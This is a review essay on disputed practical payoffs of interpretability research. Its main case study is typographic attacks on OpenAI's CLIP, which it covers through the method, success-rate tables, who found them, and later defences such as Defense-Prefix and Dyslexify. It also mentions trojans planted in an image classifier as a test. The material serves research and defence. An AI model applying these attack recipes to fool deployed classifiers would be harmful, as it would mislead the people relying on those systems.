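# Claimed practical payoffs of interpretability research before 2024

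## The dispute over usefulness and how each example is judged

Interpretability research explains what a trained neural network computes by examining its internals (the numbers stored and produced inside it) rather than its inputs and outputs. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a network's parts into algorithms that a person can follow. Much of the interest comes from people who worry about the safety of advanced AI and hope to check a system by looking inside it. Around 2022 and 2023, several researchers, some of them from within the field, complained that engineers had got almost nothing usable out of this work. Defenders replied with examples. Judging those examples is easier than judging whether interpretability is worthwhile in general, and it depends on who found what, how they found it, and what anyone did with it afterwards.

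### What researchers look at inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation made up of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a stored number, called a weight, then adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it, so an image classifier starts from pixel values and ends with a score for each possible label. During training, a program runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output. No engineer sets the weights by hand or decides what a particular neuron is for. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that whoever runs the network can see every neuron and connection, and can watch which neurons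 activate when it answers a question. Even with this access, researchers understand very little about how the network works.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of activations for each token's position. Some components work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head assigns a weight to each earlier token, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. A circuit is a small set of connected heads or neurons that carries out one identifiable computation.

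One common technique is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network to see what changes. In 2018 David Bau and colleagues studied a network that generated pictures of churches, often with trees. They marked the trees in the pictures and found the units most responsible for those regions. When they switched those units off, the trees disappeared. Ablation is the most direct evidence that a part matters, but a small effect does not prove that the part was unused, because other parts of the network sometimes make up for the loss.

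A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to read out one property. For example, to find out whether a model's activations carry information about a text's language, a researcher can record the activations on French and non-French sentences, fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and check it on new sentences. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the researcher has to intervene on the network to find out whether the network uses it.

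The alternative to interpretability is behavioural testing, which means learning about a model only from its outputs on chosen inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, compares this approach to earlier psychology, which treated the mind as a black box because it lacked tools for looking inside. The comparison makes interpretability look slightly better than it should, because behavioural testing takes few resources and, critics argued, is often enough.

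### The critics' charge

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the most detailed case that interpretability research had been of little practical use. He set it out in his "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", a dozen blog posts from early 2023, which he discussed on the podcast AXRP that year. He noted that one database listed 5,199 interpretability papers, but practitioners rarely used interpretability tools in real applications. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability in particular had produced few debugging techniques, editing techniques or network designs that could compete with what engineers already had. Others had raised related doubts for years (in 2016, Zachary Lipton was questioning what "interpretability" meant), but Casper addressed the AI safety community, which had put many of its hopes and junior researchers into this approach.

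Casper's first complaint was that mechanistic researchers tended to study toy tasks, using small networks, or small pieces of larger ones, on problems that a person could solve with a short program. This gave them an unrealistic advantage because they could guess the algorithm and then look for it, whereas engineers use neural networks for exactly the problems where nobody can write the program. The work also took a lot of expert labour per network, which suggests it would be hard to scale to systems many times larger. Casper found most of the explanations fairly convincing and thought exploratory work should continue, but he objected that it made up most of the effort and that researchers had so rarely used their explanations for anything.

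Casper also objected to judging interpretations by intuition, and illustrated the problem with an imaginary neuron. A researcher generates an image that most excites the neuron, sees something like a dog, and announces a dog detector. To Casper, this is only a hypothesis. The researcher then finds that the neuron responds more to photographs of dogs than to other photographs. This is still weak evidence, since a neuron can correlate with dogs while doing something more complicated. Finally, the researcher ablates the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, including dogs unlike those in its training data, but performs as before on everything else. In his view, only this last result shows that the interpretation is useful.

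To gauge how common the weaker standards were, Casper examined every paper with "interpretability" in its title accepted at NeurIPS 2021, the largest AI conference. There were four, and he judged that none had tested its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. The sample is small, one of the four papers was not about neural networks, and a title search misses most of the field. But he fixed the selection rule before reading the papers, which most critiques of this kind do not do.

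What would count, then? Casper named three kinds of useful result:

- predicting how a network will behave on new inputs, for example by finding inputs that make it fail;
- controlling what a network does by guiding edits to it;
- replacing a network, or part of one, with something simpler that does the same nontrivial job.

He argued that the list is complete, since an engineer can work with the inputs, change the system, or throw it out. He and his co-authors also built a test of the first kind. They planted twelve trojans, hidden faults that are each set off by a particular trigger, in an image classifier. They then asked people to identify the triggers in a multiple-choice test using interpretability tools. They knew of only nine suitable tools, and even the better ones led people to the right answer less than half the time on average.

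Charbel-Raphaël, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023) that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do it without. This is a stronger claim than Casper's, which was that the tools were not yet competitive. Casper's own posts listed about twenty earlier works that had done something engineers would want, many of them from outside the mechanistic branch. He used such results as a yardstick, asking readers how impressed they would be if researchers had reached the same results by analysing circuits. In his view, a method should get no extra credit for being difficult or interesting.

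### The defenders' examples and concessions

The most compact reply came later, from Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called it unfair to say that the field had led to no improvements, and offered these cases:

- In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a method for tracing what an image classifier responds to, and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.
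- The discovery of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, led to better state space models, which are language models built largely without attention. He named two, BASED and H3.
- Causal abstraction, a way of matching the steps of a human-readable algorithm to parts of a network, improved the steering of language models through their internals.
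- The discovery of register tokens, extra blank positions in the input, improved transformers that process images.

Potts added the long study of attention sinks, the tokens that attention heads focus on for no obvious reason. Other defenders point to typographic attacks on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text and misclassifies a picture when someone adds written words to it. Defenders also often cite the analysis of grokking, in which a network suddenly moves from memorising its training examples to generalising, long after its training accuracy is perfect. Other common examples are methods for editing single facts in a language model, activation atlases (visual maps of what an image classifier represents), and steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour.

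Part of the disagreement is over what counts as interpretability. Potts includes free-form, ad hoc analysis of how networks learn and behave, which lets him claim nearly every major innovation in the field, including newer ways of encoding word order in transformers. But if any careful look at a model qualifies, no improvement could count against his claim. The narrower definition, which requires someone to have examined the model's internals, keeps most of his examples and makes the claim falsifiable. He concedes the critics' point on safety, where he says gains seem to have come mostly from behavioural evaluation, adjustments to training and sound software design, and he has no interpretability success story to offer.

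Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made an earlier concession in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a debate on the forum LessWrong dated 1 December 2023. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, opened by saying that current work was not useful and was "very far from being useful". Nanda basically agreed that the work was "not currently useful for actual, non-interp things" that people might care about. He hesitated over "very far", mostly because nobody can be confident about where a young field is heading. He also thought that an explanation could be useful without being complete, and that networks had turned out to contain more intelligible structure than they might have.

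Nanda's team has since changed how it judges its work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk dated 1 December 2025, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little from the team's earlier metrics about whether a technique was useful. Under Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team now measures progress on concrete "proxy tasks" and tries the simplest methods first.

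### Four questions for a claimed payoff

A payoff, in the sense that matters to this dispute, is a tool, fix, design change or discovered fault that an engineer could use. The critics' complaints and the defenders' concessions suggest four questions to put to any claim of one:

1. Did study of the internals lead to the finding?
2. Did a tool or fix follow?
3. Did it beat a simpler method in a fair comparison?
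4. Is it in use?

Interpretability can be credited with discovering a phenomenon only if researchers had not already noticed it by other means. Charbel-Raphaël observed that researchers mostly notice a phenomenon by ordinary measurement and examine the network's internals afterwards to explain it, and he asked readers for counterexamples. Such an explanation may still be correct and valuable.

The link between an insight and a later tool can be loose, which can make it hard to judge whether the tool followed from the insight. Potts once suggested to Casper that a family of fine-tuning methods, inspired by experiments in which researchers swap activations between runs of a model, was a real success for interpretability. Casper found the point useful but was not persuaded, because the methods drew on a general idea from interpretability and not on a specific discovery about a mechanism. There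 is no clear boundary, but a design that copies a mechanism found inside a network has a much better claim to be a payoff of interpretability than one whose inventors had only read about the mechanism.

Critics mostly compare interpretability with simpler methods that could reach the same result without explaining the model's internals, such as testing behaviour, prompting, fine-tuning the model on more examples, or reading the data. Collin Burns and colleagues found directions in a language model's activations that predicted whether the model was saying something false. Charbel-Raphaël complained that they had not tried the obvious alternative of fine-tuning the model. He raised a similar objection to a 2020 method for removing the neurons behind a classifier's biases, asking what would have happened if someone had just added pictures of black women to the training data. These are fair challenges,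 but where nobody has run the comparison, nobody knows which method works better.

Few mechanistic results pass this test even now. In a later review of the post, Charbel-Raphaël still could not name a mechanistic technique that did better than classical ones on a realistic task, unless the task was interpretability itself. He quoted Casper's praise for a 2023 study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers extracted new concepts from the network and taught them to skilled players. Casper thought this would have been hard to do any other way, but Charbel-Raphaël saw it as closer to a very detailed study of behaviour, with some help from the network's internals.

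Real-world use is the strictest standard and also the hardest to check, since companies do not publish everything they do. In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël knew of no interpretability technique used in production in a leading model such as ChatGPT. He noted that the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion relied on a crude similarity score between each generated image and a list of forbidden concepts. He had also run two hackathons on spurious correlations, where a model relies on a misleading cue, and none of the participants used interpretability tools, although he had strongly encouraged them to. He admitted that this was weak evidence, and it is, but the participants did have a problem suited to these tools.

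### What the four questions miss

An engineer's test leaves out understanding that becomes useful only later, or that matters for its own sake. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, replied to Charbel-Raphaël that major breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, he argued, and it would have made little sense to ask Galileo for the practical value of astronomy. Interpretability seemed to him the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and he thought that was reason enough to pursue it.

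Charbel-Raphaël objected that the same argument could defend any research programme. Ngo replied that one can still identify promising science by looking for deep problems that show striking phenomena and give rapid feedback from reality. Both have a point. Ngo conceded that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability, and Charbel-Raphaël later wrote that he should have been more charitable about the indirect benefits of understanding models.

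David Bau, who worked on the church experiment, defends the field on different grounds. Bau (2025) asks whether people will still understand the world once it is full of intelligent machines, and holds that the most important interpretability research improves human insight. On this view, it matters little if an analysis yields no tool.

The 2023 dialogue contains a more demanding rule for research without an immediate use. Buck Shlegeris, one of the participants, wanted each project to have either a way to ground the work empirically, most easily by being useful for some task and getting better at it over time, or a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful. He thought ryan_greenblatt and colleagues should worry about projects with neither, but he did not ask for a worked-out plan for every project's eventual impact.

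## Typographic attacks on CLIP: how they were found

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described an easy way to fool OpenAI's CLIP model. When they stuck a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a green apple, CLIP labelled the photograph as an iPod instead of an apple, with near certainty. Because their article, published in Distill, was mainly about CLIP's neurons, defenders of interpretability present the attack as a fault found by looking inside a network. But CLIP's developers already knew that it could read text in images, and it is unclear from the article's credits how much studying the neurons contributed to the discovery.

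### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP consists of two networks that OpenAI trained together. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. At every training step they compared each of 32,768 images with each of the 32,768 captions, about a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 were real pairs. Training adjusted both networks to raise the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lower it for all the others. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and runs from −1 to 1.

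The team first tried to train a model to write out each image's caption word for word, but it learned too slowly. Matching images with captions is easier, and it rewards the model for using anything in the picture that helps pick out the right caption, which often includes text. A photograph of a shop front, for example, is easier to match with its caption if the model can read the name over the door. Nothing in the training teaches CLIP to treat a written name differently from the thing it names.

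Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it to recognise, which is known as zero-shot classification. An engineer writes one caption per category, such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and runs them through the text encoder. CLIP then compares the picture with every caption and converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(s · cos(I, Tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos(I, Tⱼ))

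Here I is the list of numbers for the image, Tₖ is the list for caption k, and s is a scaling factor that the model learns in training. The model chooses the label whose caption has the highest probability. On ImageNet's 1,000 categories, this method was right 76.2% of the time. That matched ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures, though CLIP used none of those labelled pictures.

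CLIP divides probability among the captions it is given, so it can only give answers that the engineer listed. Radford and colleagues called this a significant restriction. The formula also magnifies small differences in cosine similarity. With s at 100, the maximum they allowed, a lead of only 0.05 makes one caption about 150 times as probable as another. A label with 98% confidence may therefore be only slightly more similar to the image than its rivals.

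CLIP's accuracy also depends on the wording of the captions. Putting "A photo of a" in front of the bare label raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging over 80 phrasings added another 3.5.

Engineers can also classify images without captions by training a probe on the image encoder's activations for labelled pictures. Goh's team used both methods, and the difference matters when judging the attack.

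### Neurons for one idea in several forms

Goh and colleagues studied the image encoder, mainly the last layer of neurons before CLIP condenses the picture into its final list of numbers. They examined four CLIP models, focusing on one medium-sized model. For each neuron, they collected the pictures that activated it most strongly. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an artificial image step by step to maximise the neuron's activation. They then made images of thousands of written English words and recorded which ones activated the neuron.

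Many neurons responded to a single idea however it appeared. One responded to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings of the character, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The researchers called these multimodal neurons and compared them with cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. A face-detecting neuron in an older image classifier responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

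They based these descriptions on more than a few striking pictures. In a sample of 50 neurons, they judged 76% to be interpretable, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%. For a neuron that seemed to detect Donald Trump, they gathered about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand, without knowing how strongly each one had activated it. More than 90% of the images with the highest activations were related to Trump. Images of associates such as Mike Pence activated the neuron more weakly.

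This partly answers Stephen Casper's complaint about researchers who see a dog in a picture and conclude that they have found a dog detector, but it still shows only what a neuron responds to. Single neurons also do not account for everything CLIP can do. OpenAI reported in a post announcing the research that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco neuron and no obvious combination of neurons that recognised the city.

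The team also found neurons with ugly associations. One responded to words about terrorism and Islam, and another responded to dark-skinned people and gorillas. Behavioural testing had already found a similar error and measured how often it happened. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP face photographs and included some non-human categories among the possible labels, it put 14.4% of the Black faces into those categories, against 5.5% of the white ones. The second neuron suggests a possible source of such errors.

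### From a written word to a wrong label

The clearest example of the attack involves a poodle and some dollar signs. It works like this:

1. The attacker puts the text "$$$" over a photograph of a poodle.
2. The text activates neuron 1330, which the researchers called the finance neuron. In ordinary pictures this neuron responds to piggy banks, among other things.
3. The classifier counts a high activation in this neuron as evidence for the label "piggy bank".
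4. That evidence outweighs the evidence for a poodle, and the label changes to "piggy bank".

Goh and colleagues trained a probe that used only about three neurons per ImageNet category to see how much the classifier could depend on one neuron. The right answer was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but remarkable for so few neurons. One misleading activation can easily decide the label in such a classifier. The attack also worked on classifiers that use all the neurons, even though they have more evidence to draw on.

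OpenAI described the trick as "forcing the finance neuron to fire", but the researchers controlled only the picture, and covering a picture in dollar signs changes a great many activations at once. Ablating neuron 1330 would have tested step 3 by showing whether the label went back to poodle. They reported no such test for the attack, although they had intervened directly on neurons to check their account of how CLIP represents emotions. In that test, they artificially raised single neurons while the model processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the matching emotion word went up. The finance neuron is therefore a plausible explanation of the piggy bank label, and it led the researchers to text that worked, but they did not show that the attack depends on it.

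### How often the attack worked

Handwritten notes make good demonstrations, but they are slow to produce, so the team automated the attack. They pasted the same text at the same eight places on each picture, in one font, without tuning the positions to the picture. They did this to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted a success whenever the intended wrong label came out on top, leaving out pictures that already had that label. Before the attack the classifier got 74.2% of the images right. Goh and colleagues put the success rate of their best attacks at 97%, with about 7% of the pixels changed. Four of their results show how much the rate varied, and where the text came from:

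| Text added | Intended wrong label | Pixels changed | Success rate | How they found the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% | inspecting neurons |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% | trying category names |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% | inspecting neurons |
| "$$$" | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% | inspecting neurons |

The researchers found attack words in two ways. They looked for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text and checked which label the text would push the model towards. They also ran a brute-force search through ImageNet's category names for short ones that worked as attacks on their own, which produced "pizza", "rifle", "radio", "library" and "iPod". In one example, the classifier's first choice for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5%. After the researchers added "pizza" to the photograph eight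 times, it gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

The neurons had no clear advantage as a source of attacks. The most successful text in the table came from them, but "shark", which came from trying names, did better than the other two texts from the neurons. Someone could also guess that "trash" might go with a waste container without studying a network. The dollar signs are the best evidence that the neurons were useful, since a tester working through category names would never have tried them, but they were the least successful of the four texts.

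The attack also worked with photographs of handwritten text, which made the fault worrying outside the laboratory. Earlier researchers had fooled image classifiers with printed patches and specially made objects, but they needed a computer to design them. A typographic attack requires only a pen and the knowledge that the model can read text, not access to the model. Goh and colleagues noted that the attack was open to anyone, "including six year olds". Unlike the older attacks, it does not work on classifiers that cannot read.

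Other people repeated and extended the attack within weeks. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Noever, 2021) tested many variations on CLIP and on an image-only classifier. The word "bee" on a Granny Smith apple produced the label "bee", in one case with more than 98% confidence. Text size mattered. A small "bike" on a picture of a Model T Ford lowered CLIP's confidence without changing the label, while larger text reading "mountain bike" or "oxcart" changed it. On a crossword puzzle, the words "meat loaf" changed the label only if they were large enough to stand out from the letters around them. When the letters of the word "alphabet" were made out of spider-web images, CLIP gave the label "spider web" instead of "alphabet".

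They summed up the pattern as "read first, look later", which oversimplifies their results. They picked their examples by hand and gave no success rates, so the study suggests conditions under which the attack may work but doesn't show how often it succeeds. Although the subtitle refers to attacks on multimodal neurons, they judged every attack only by the model's output label.

In another, quicker follow-up, the AI researcher Stanislav Fort wrote the names of ten categories by hand, scanned them and pasted them onto the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Fort reported in *Pixels still beat text* that stickers with the correct name raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%, and that a sticker with a wrong name would typically change the label. Changing the pixels of the stickered pictures by amounts too small to notice could override the sticker, and adding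 a fresh sticker could override the pixel changes. CLIP therefore had a worse weakness than writing, but calculating the right pixel changes takes access to the model's weights.

### Whether the apple was really a mistake

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, thought the word "attack" made CLIP seem less capable than it was. CLIP was shown an apple with a note saying "iPod" on it and had to complete a caption using a single ImageNet category, and "an apple with a note on it" was not one of the choices. Shah suggested that the model might well represent both the apple and the note, and warned against saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod".

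The writer Gwern Branwen replied that people had already settled the question, and pointed to a Twitter thread and a video in which better captions largely removed the error. Shah accepted this and planned to tell readers of the Alignment Newsletter that better prompts significantly reduce these errors. This fits an earlier finding by CLIP's developers that category names alone are often ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate "crane" categories for the bird and the construction machine.

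The objection is a good one for zero-shot classification, because an engineer can add a caption that mentions the note, and CLIP can then choose a description that fits the whole picture. But the evidence consisted of demonstrations, not measured success rates, and the objection is much weaker against the automated tests. The success rates for "trash" and the other texts came from a probe trained on labelled photographs, so there were no captions to reword. The labels in its training data named the object in each picture, so the correct label for a poodle with dollar signs on it was still "poodle". The probe got such pictures wrong because the activations it relied on had changed.

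The objection also does little to help an engineer who has a fixed list of labels and cannot know what will be written on the next picture. Rewording the captions is still worth trying first, because it takes almost no effort and requires no knowledge of neurons. Researchers later built more thorough defences.

### Who found it

Before anyone published on CLIP's neurons, its developers had noticed that it could read. Radford and colleagues wrote that they had seen a primitive ability to recognise text "early during the development of CLIP", and that it improved steadily throughout the project. They then measured it with behavioural tests on five datasets. Without any task-specific training, CLIP correctly read 90% of words cropped from photographs, but only 51% of house numbers from street images. On handwritten digits it scored 88.4%, worse than a very simple classifier working directly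 from the pixels.

All five datasets in the original paper test whether CLIP can use text, and none tests whether it can ignore text that disagrees with the picture. The paper's long discussion of CLIP's limitations covers counting, unfamiliar handwriting and much else, but does not mention that a written word could override the object pictured.

According to the author credits at the end of the Distill article by Gabriel Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford, CLIP's lead developer, "first observed that CLIP was learning to read". Radford also advised Goh on the project every week, and proposed typographic attacks as a research direction "upon the discovery that CLIP was using text to classify images". Chelsea Voss then investigated the attacks with both probes and zero-shot classification, confirmed that they were real, and found the ones that worked "in the wild". The credits also list Goh as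 the first to discover multimodal neurons.

The credits do not mention who discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images, or how. The claim for interpretability depends on how it was discovered. If the team learned it from the neurons, studying the internals led to the attack, but if Radford or somebody else saw it in the labels that CLIP gave to pictures with writing in them, the team used the neurons to explain it afterwards.

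The article's account suggests that studying the neurons led to the attack. Goh and colleagues say that the neurons reacted so strongly to text that they wondered whether handwriting alone would fool the model. OpenAI described the events in the same order, and thought that interpretability tools could more broadly help practitioners "preempt potential problems". That claim was mainly about CLIP's biases, though defenders could fairly extend it to the attack. But articles tend to present results in the order that makes most sense to a reader, which may not be the order in which they were found.

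A better argument for crediting the neurons is that outsiders did not find the text attack first. OpenAI had announced CLIP two months earlier, and Fort had already published a way to fool it by changing pixels. Fort learned about the text attack from OpenAI's post and called it "in retrospect predictable (alas!)". However, Fort lacked Radford's long experience of watching CLIP learn to read.

Once somebody knew that CLIP recognised both objects and words, the obvious next question was what it did when they conflicted, which could be tested with a marker pen. Most of the published attacks also came from trying category names, which takes no knowledge of the internals. Behavioural testing therefore has the stronger claim to being the easier method and, judging by the credits, at least an equal claim to the original idea. Neither side can point to a record of when somebody first saw the text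 override the object.

The neuron study did contribute three things of its own. It offered an explanation, that CLIP uses some of the same neurons for an object and for its written name. It supplied a few attack texts that were not category names, most surprisingly dollar signs. It also brought the fault to public attention, helped by a demonstration that was easy to understand. VICE's *Ultra Sophisticated Computer Vision Defeated by Pen and Paper* described the fault as a weakness in a model that could read, without mentioning the neurons, and mistakenly wrote "iPad" instead of "iPod".

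By the standard of the four questions, this is a real fault that engineers needed to know about, and interpretability researchers published it. It is a much weaker example of a fault that only interpretability could have found. At most, the evidence suggests that the neuron study prompted OpenAI's team to test and explain the problem. A simple behavioural test would also have exposed it, and OpenAI, as CLIP's developer, was already well placed to suspect it.

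## Typographic attacks on CLIP: the defences that followed

Several research groups built defences against typographic attacks, and each described how it did so, which makes interpretability's contribution easier to judge here than in the discovery of the attack. The three best-known defences from before 2024 owed little or nothing to the study of CLIP's neurons. A defence from 2025 did depend on examining the network's internals. It performs well compared with defences that rely on training, although blurring the text has outperformed it.

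### Defences before 2024

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, made the most use of what Goh and colleagues had found. They cited the multimodal neurons as a sign that CLIP confuses a thing with its written name. They suspected the training data, because the words on a product or a sign usually appear next to the thing they name. But CLIP could also match a picture of a random string of letters to the correct string, out of 20,000 candidates, 62% of the time. Nonsense strings have no visual meaning, so CLIP seemed to process letters separately from meanings, and it might be possible to remove one and keep the other.

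"Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP" (2022) trained a matrix to remove information about written text from the output of CLIP's image encoder. The matrix turns the 512 numbers that describe each picture into 256. Training kept a picture close to its true caption, and to a copy of itself with a word pasted on, while making the pasted word hard to recover. It also kept the matrix nearly orthogonal, so that it drops some directions without much stretching the rest. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 56.7% to 50.4%. The earlier study of CLIP's neurons motivated this work, but the researchers fitted the matrix to examples without knowing which neurons or layers read the text.

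Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, treated the attack as one more task that CLIP did badly, alongside counting objects. They pasted wrong category names onto photographs of scenes and fine-tuned CLIP to give the right label anyway. Then they blended the old weights with the new ones:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_fine-tuned

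When α is 0 the model is the original CLIP, and when α is 1 it is the fully fine-tuned version. The team chose a value in between by checking accuracy on held-out pictures, both attacked and ordinary. The method does not use any account of the model's internals. On 110 photographs of objects with notes stuck to them, a large CLIP model's accuracy rose by 41 percentage points, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

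*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) changes the captions and leaves CLIP's weights alone. People had already avoided the iPod error by rewording captions by hand, and Defense-Prefix in effect automates this. Training produces one new "word", a list of numbers with no English equivalent, which goes in front of the category name. The word is trained both to make CLIP give the right label when a wrong word is on the picture and to keep CLIP's answers on clean pictures the same. Without the second goal, average accuracy on ordinary pictures was 55.4% instead of 60.9%. Since only the captions change, the same learned word also worked in an object detector built from CLIP, with no further training.

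Azuma and Matsui compared all three defences on a small CLIP model. The figures are average accuracies on ten ordinary image datasets, on the same ten with wrong words pasted onto the images, and on three sets of photographs of real notes.

| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Pasted words | Real notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
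| Ilharco and colleagues | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Azuma and Matsui | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

This comparison comes from the paper that introduced Defense-Prefix, and its choice of a small model probably hurt weight interpolation, which Ilharco and colleagues had found to work better on larger ones. Still, all three methods help. When Charbel-Raphaël's essay against interpretability appeared a few months later, there were three published methods for fixing the fault, all of which came from training on examples.

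### How Dyslexify finds the heads that read

In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that carry information about written words. They first described their method in August 2025 and named it Dyslexify in a later version of the paper. They studied CLIP models that process images with a transformer, which splits each image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The transformer also adds a class token, which collects information from the patches through attention heads. The class token's final state becomes the list of numbers that CLIP compares with captions.

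To find where CLIP reads text, the team trained two probes at every layer on the class token's activations, using pictures with a wrong category name pasted on. One probe had to name the object and the other the pasted word. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly through the first half of the network, then improved sharply, and was more than 99% accurate by the final layer in every model. Both probes tended to improve after attention layers and get worse after the other layers, so the team concentrated on attention heads.

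Next they scored each head by the share of the class token's attention to the image, through that head, that fell on patches containing text. They measured this on 10,000 photographs with words added at the bottom. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 21%. In the smallest model the average was 27%, but a few heads scored around three times that. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy jumped only after them.

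A high score shows where a head looks, which is not yet evidence that the head matters. The team therefore ablated heads one at a time, as follows in the first version:

1. Rank all the heads by score.
2. Take the highest-ranked head that is still on and set its contribution to the class token to zero. Leave what it passes to the patches unchanged.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on ordinary labelled pictures.
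4. If the total loss is under one percentage point, leave the head off and go back to step 2. Otherwise switch it back on and stop.

The procedure changes no weights, so it needs no gradients or fine-tuning. It removed 6 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest model, and not much more than a tenth of the heads in any model.

The team also tested whether these heads transmit the word. Forcing the chosen heads to attend less to the picture removed much of the wrong word's influence on the label, and forcing them to attend more increased it. Goh and colleagues had reported no such test of the finance neuron. Without this intervention, one head attended strongly to pictures with added words and to a subset of ordinary ImageNet photographs, many of which had watermarks or copyright tags.

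This comes close to passing the ablation test in Stephen Casper's dog-detector example, but the ablated models can still read some text. Their accuracy at recognising cropped words fell by between 8 and 30 percentage points, but the largest still scored 54% when choosing from a short list of words. Hufe and colleagues accept that their models are unsuitable where text matters, and recommend them for safety-critical uses where being misled by a word would do more harm than failing to read it. Their main example is skin cancer detection. Misleading text cut one medical model's accuracy on a melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 81.4%.

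### Dyslexify against other defences

In the first version of their paper, Hufe and colleagues reported that Defense-Prefix did better than their method, Dyslexify, on most attack tests. For the later version they ablated 29 heads instead of 13 in the model used for the comparison, and Dyslexify did better on two of the three sets of real photographs. It scored 71.0% against Defense-Prefix's 62.2% on Azuma and Matsui's photographs, and 76.4% against 71.8% on Ilharco's. On Materzyńska's, it scored only 60.6% against 82.8%. These results come from a single model size, and the large differences between test sets suggest that the ranking depends heavily on which set is used.

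Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared both defences with a new one of their own across five model sizes in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. For each head, they trained a small network to separate the head's output into many features, then collected the pictures that activated each feature. The pictures for one feature look alike in a head that recognises objects but have little in common except the text in a head that reads, so they could identify the reading heads without any labels.

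| Defence | Ordinary pictures | Azuma and Matsui's photos | Materzyńska's photos | Ilharco's photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Dyslexify, with more data | 81.0% | 68.5% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |

The row with more data gives the results Hufe and colleagues got when they chose heads using a much larger set of pictures. Dyslexify is therefore at least competitive with Defense-Prefix, and a more careful analysis of the heads gives better results still. Dyslexify lowers ordinary accuracy by about one point. Liu and colleagues reduced that loss to about 0.2 points by suppressing a head only when its output is unusually strong, but this gave less protection.

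Two other groups have defended vision transformers by intervening on their internals. A few months before Dyslexify, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) defended CLIP in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and the team adjusted some of these features. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that steering a circuit cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while performance on clean pictures fell modestly.

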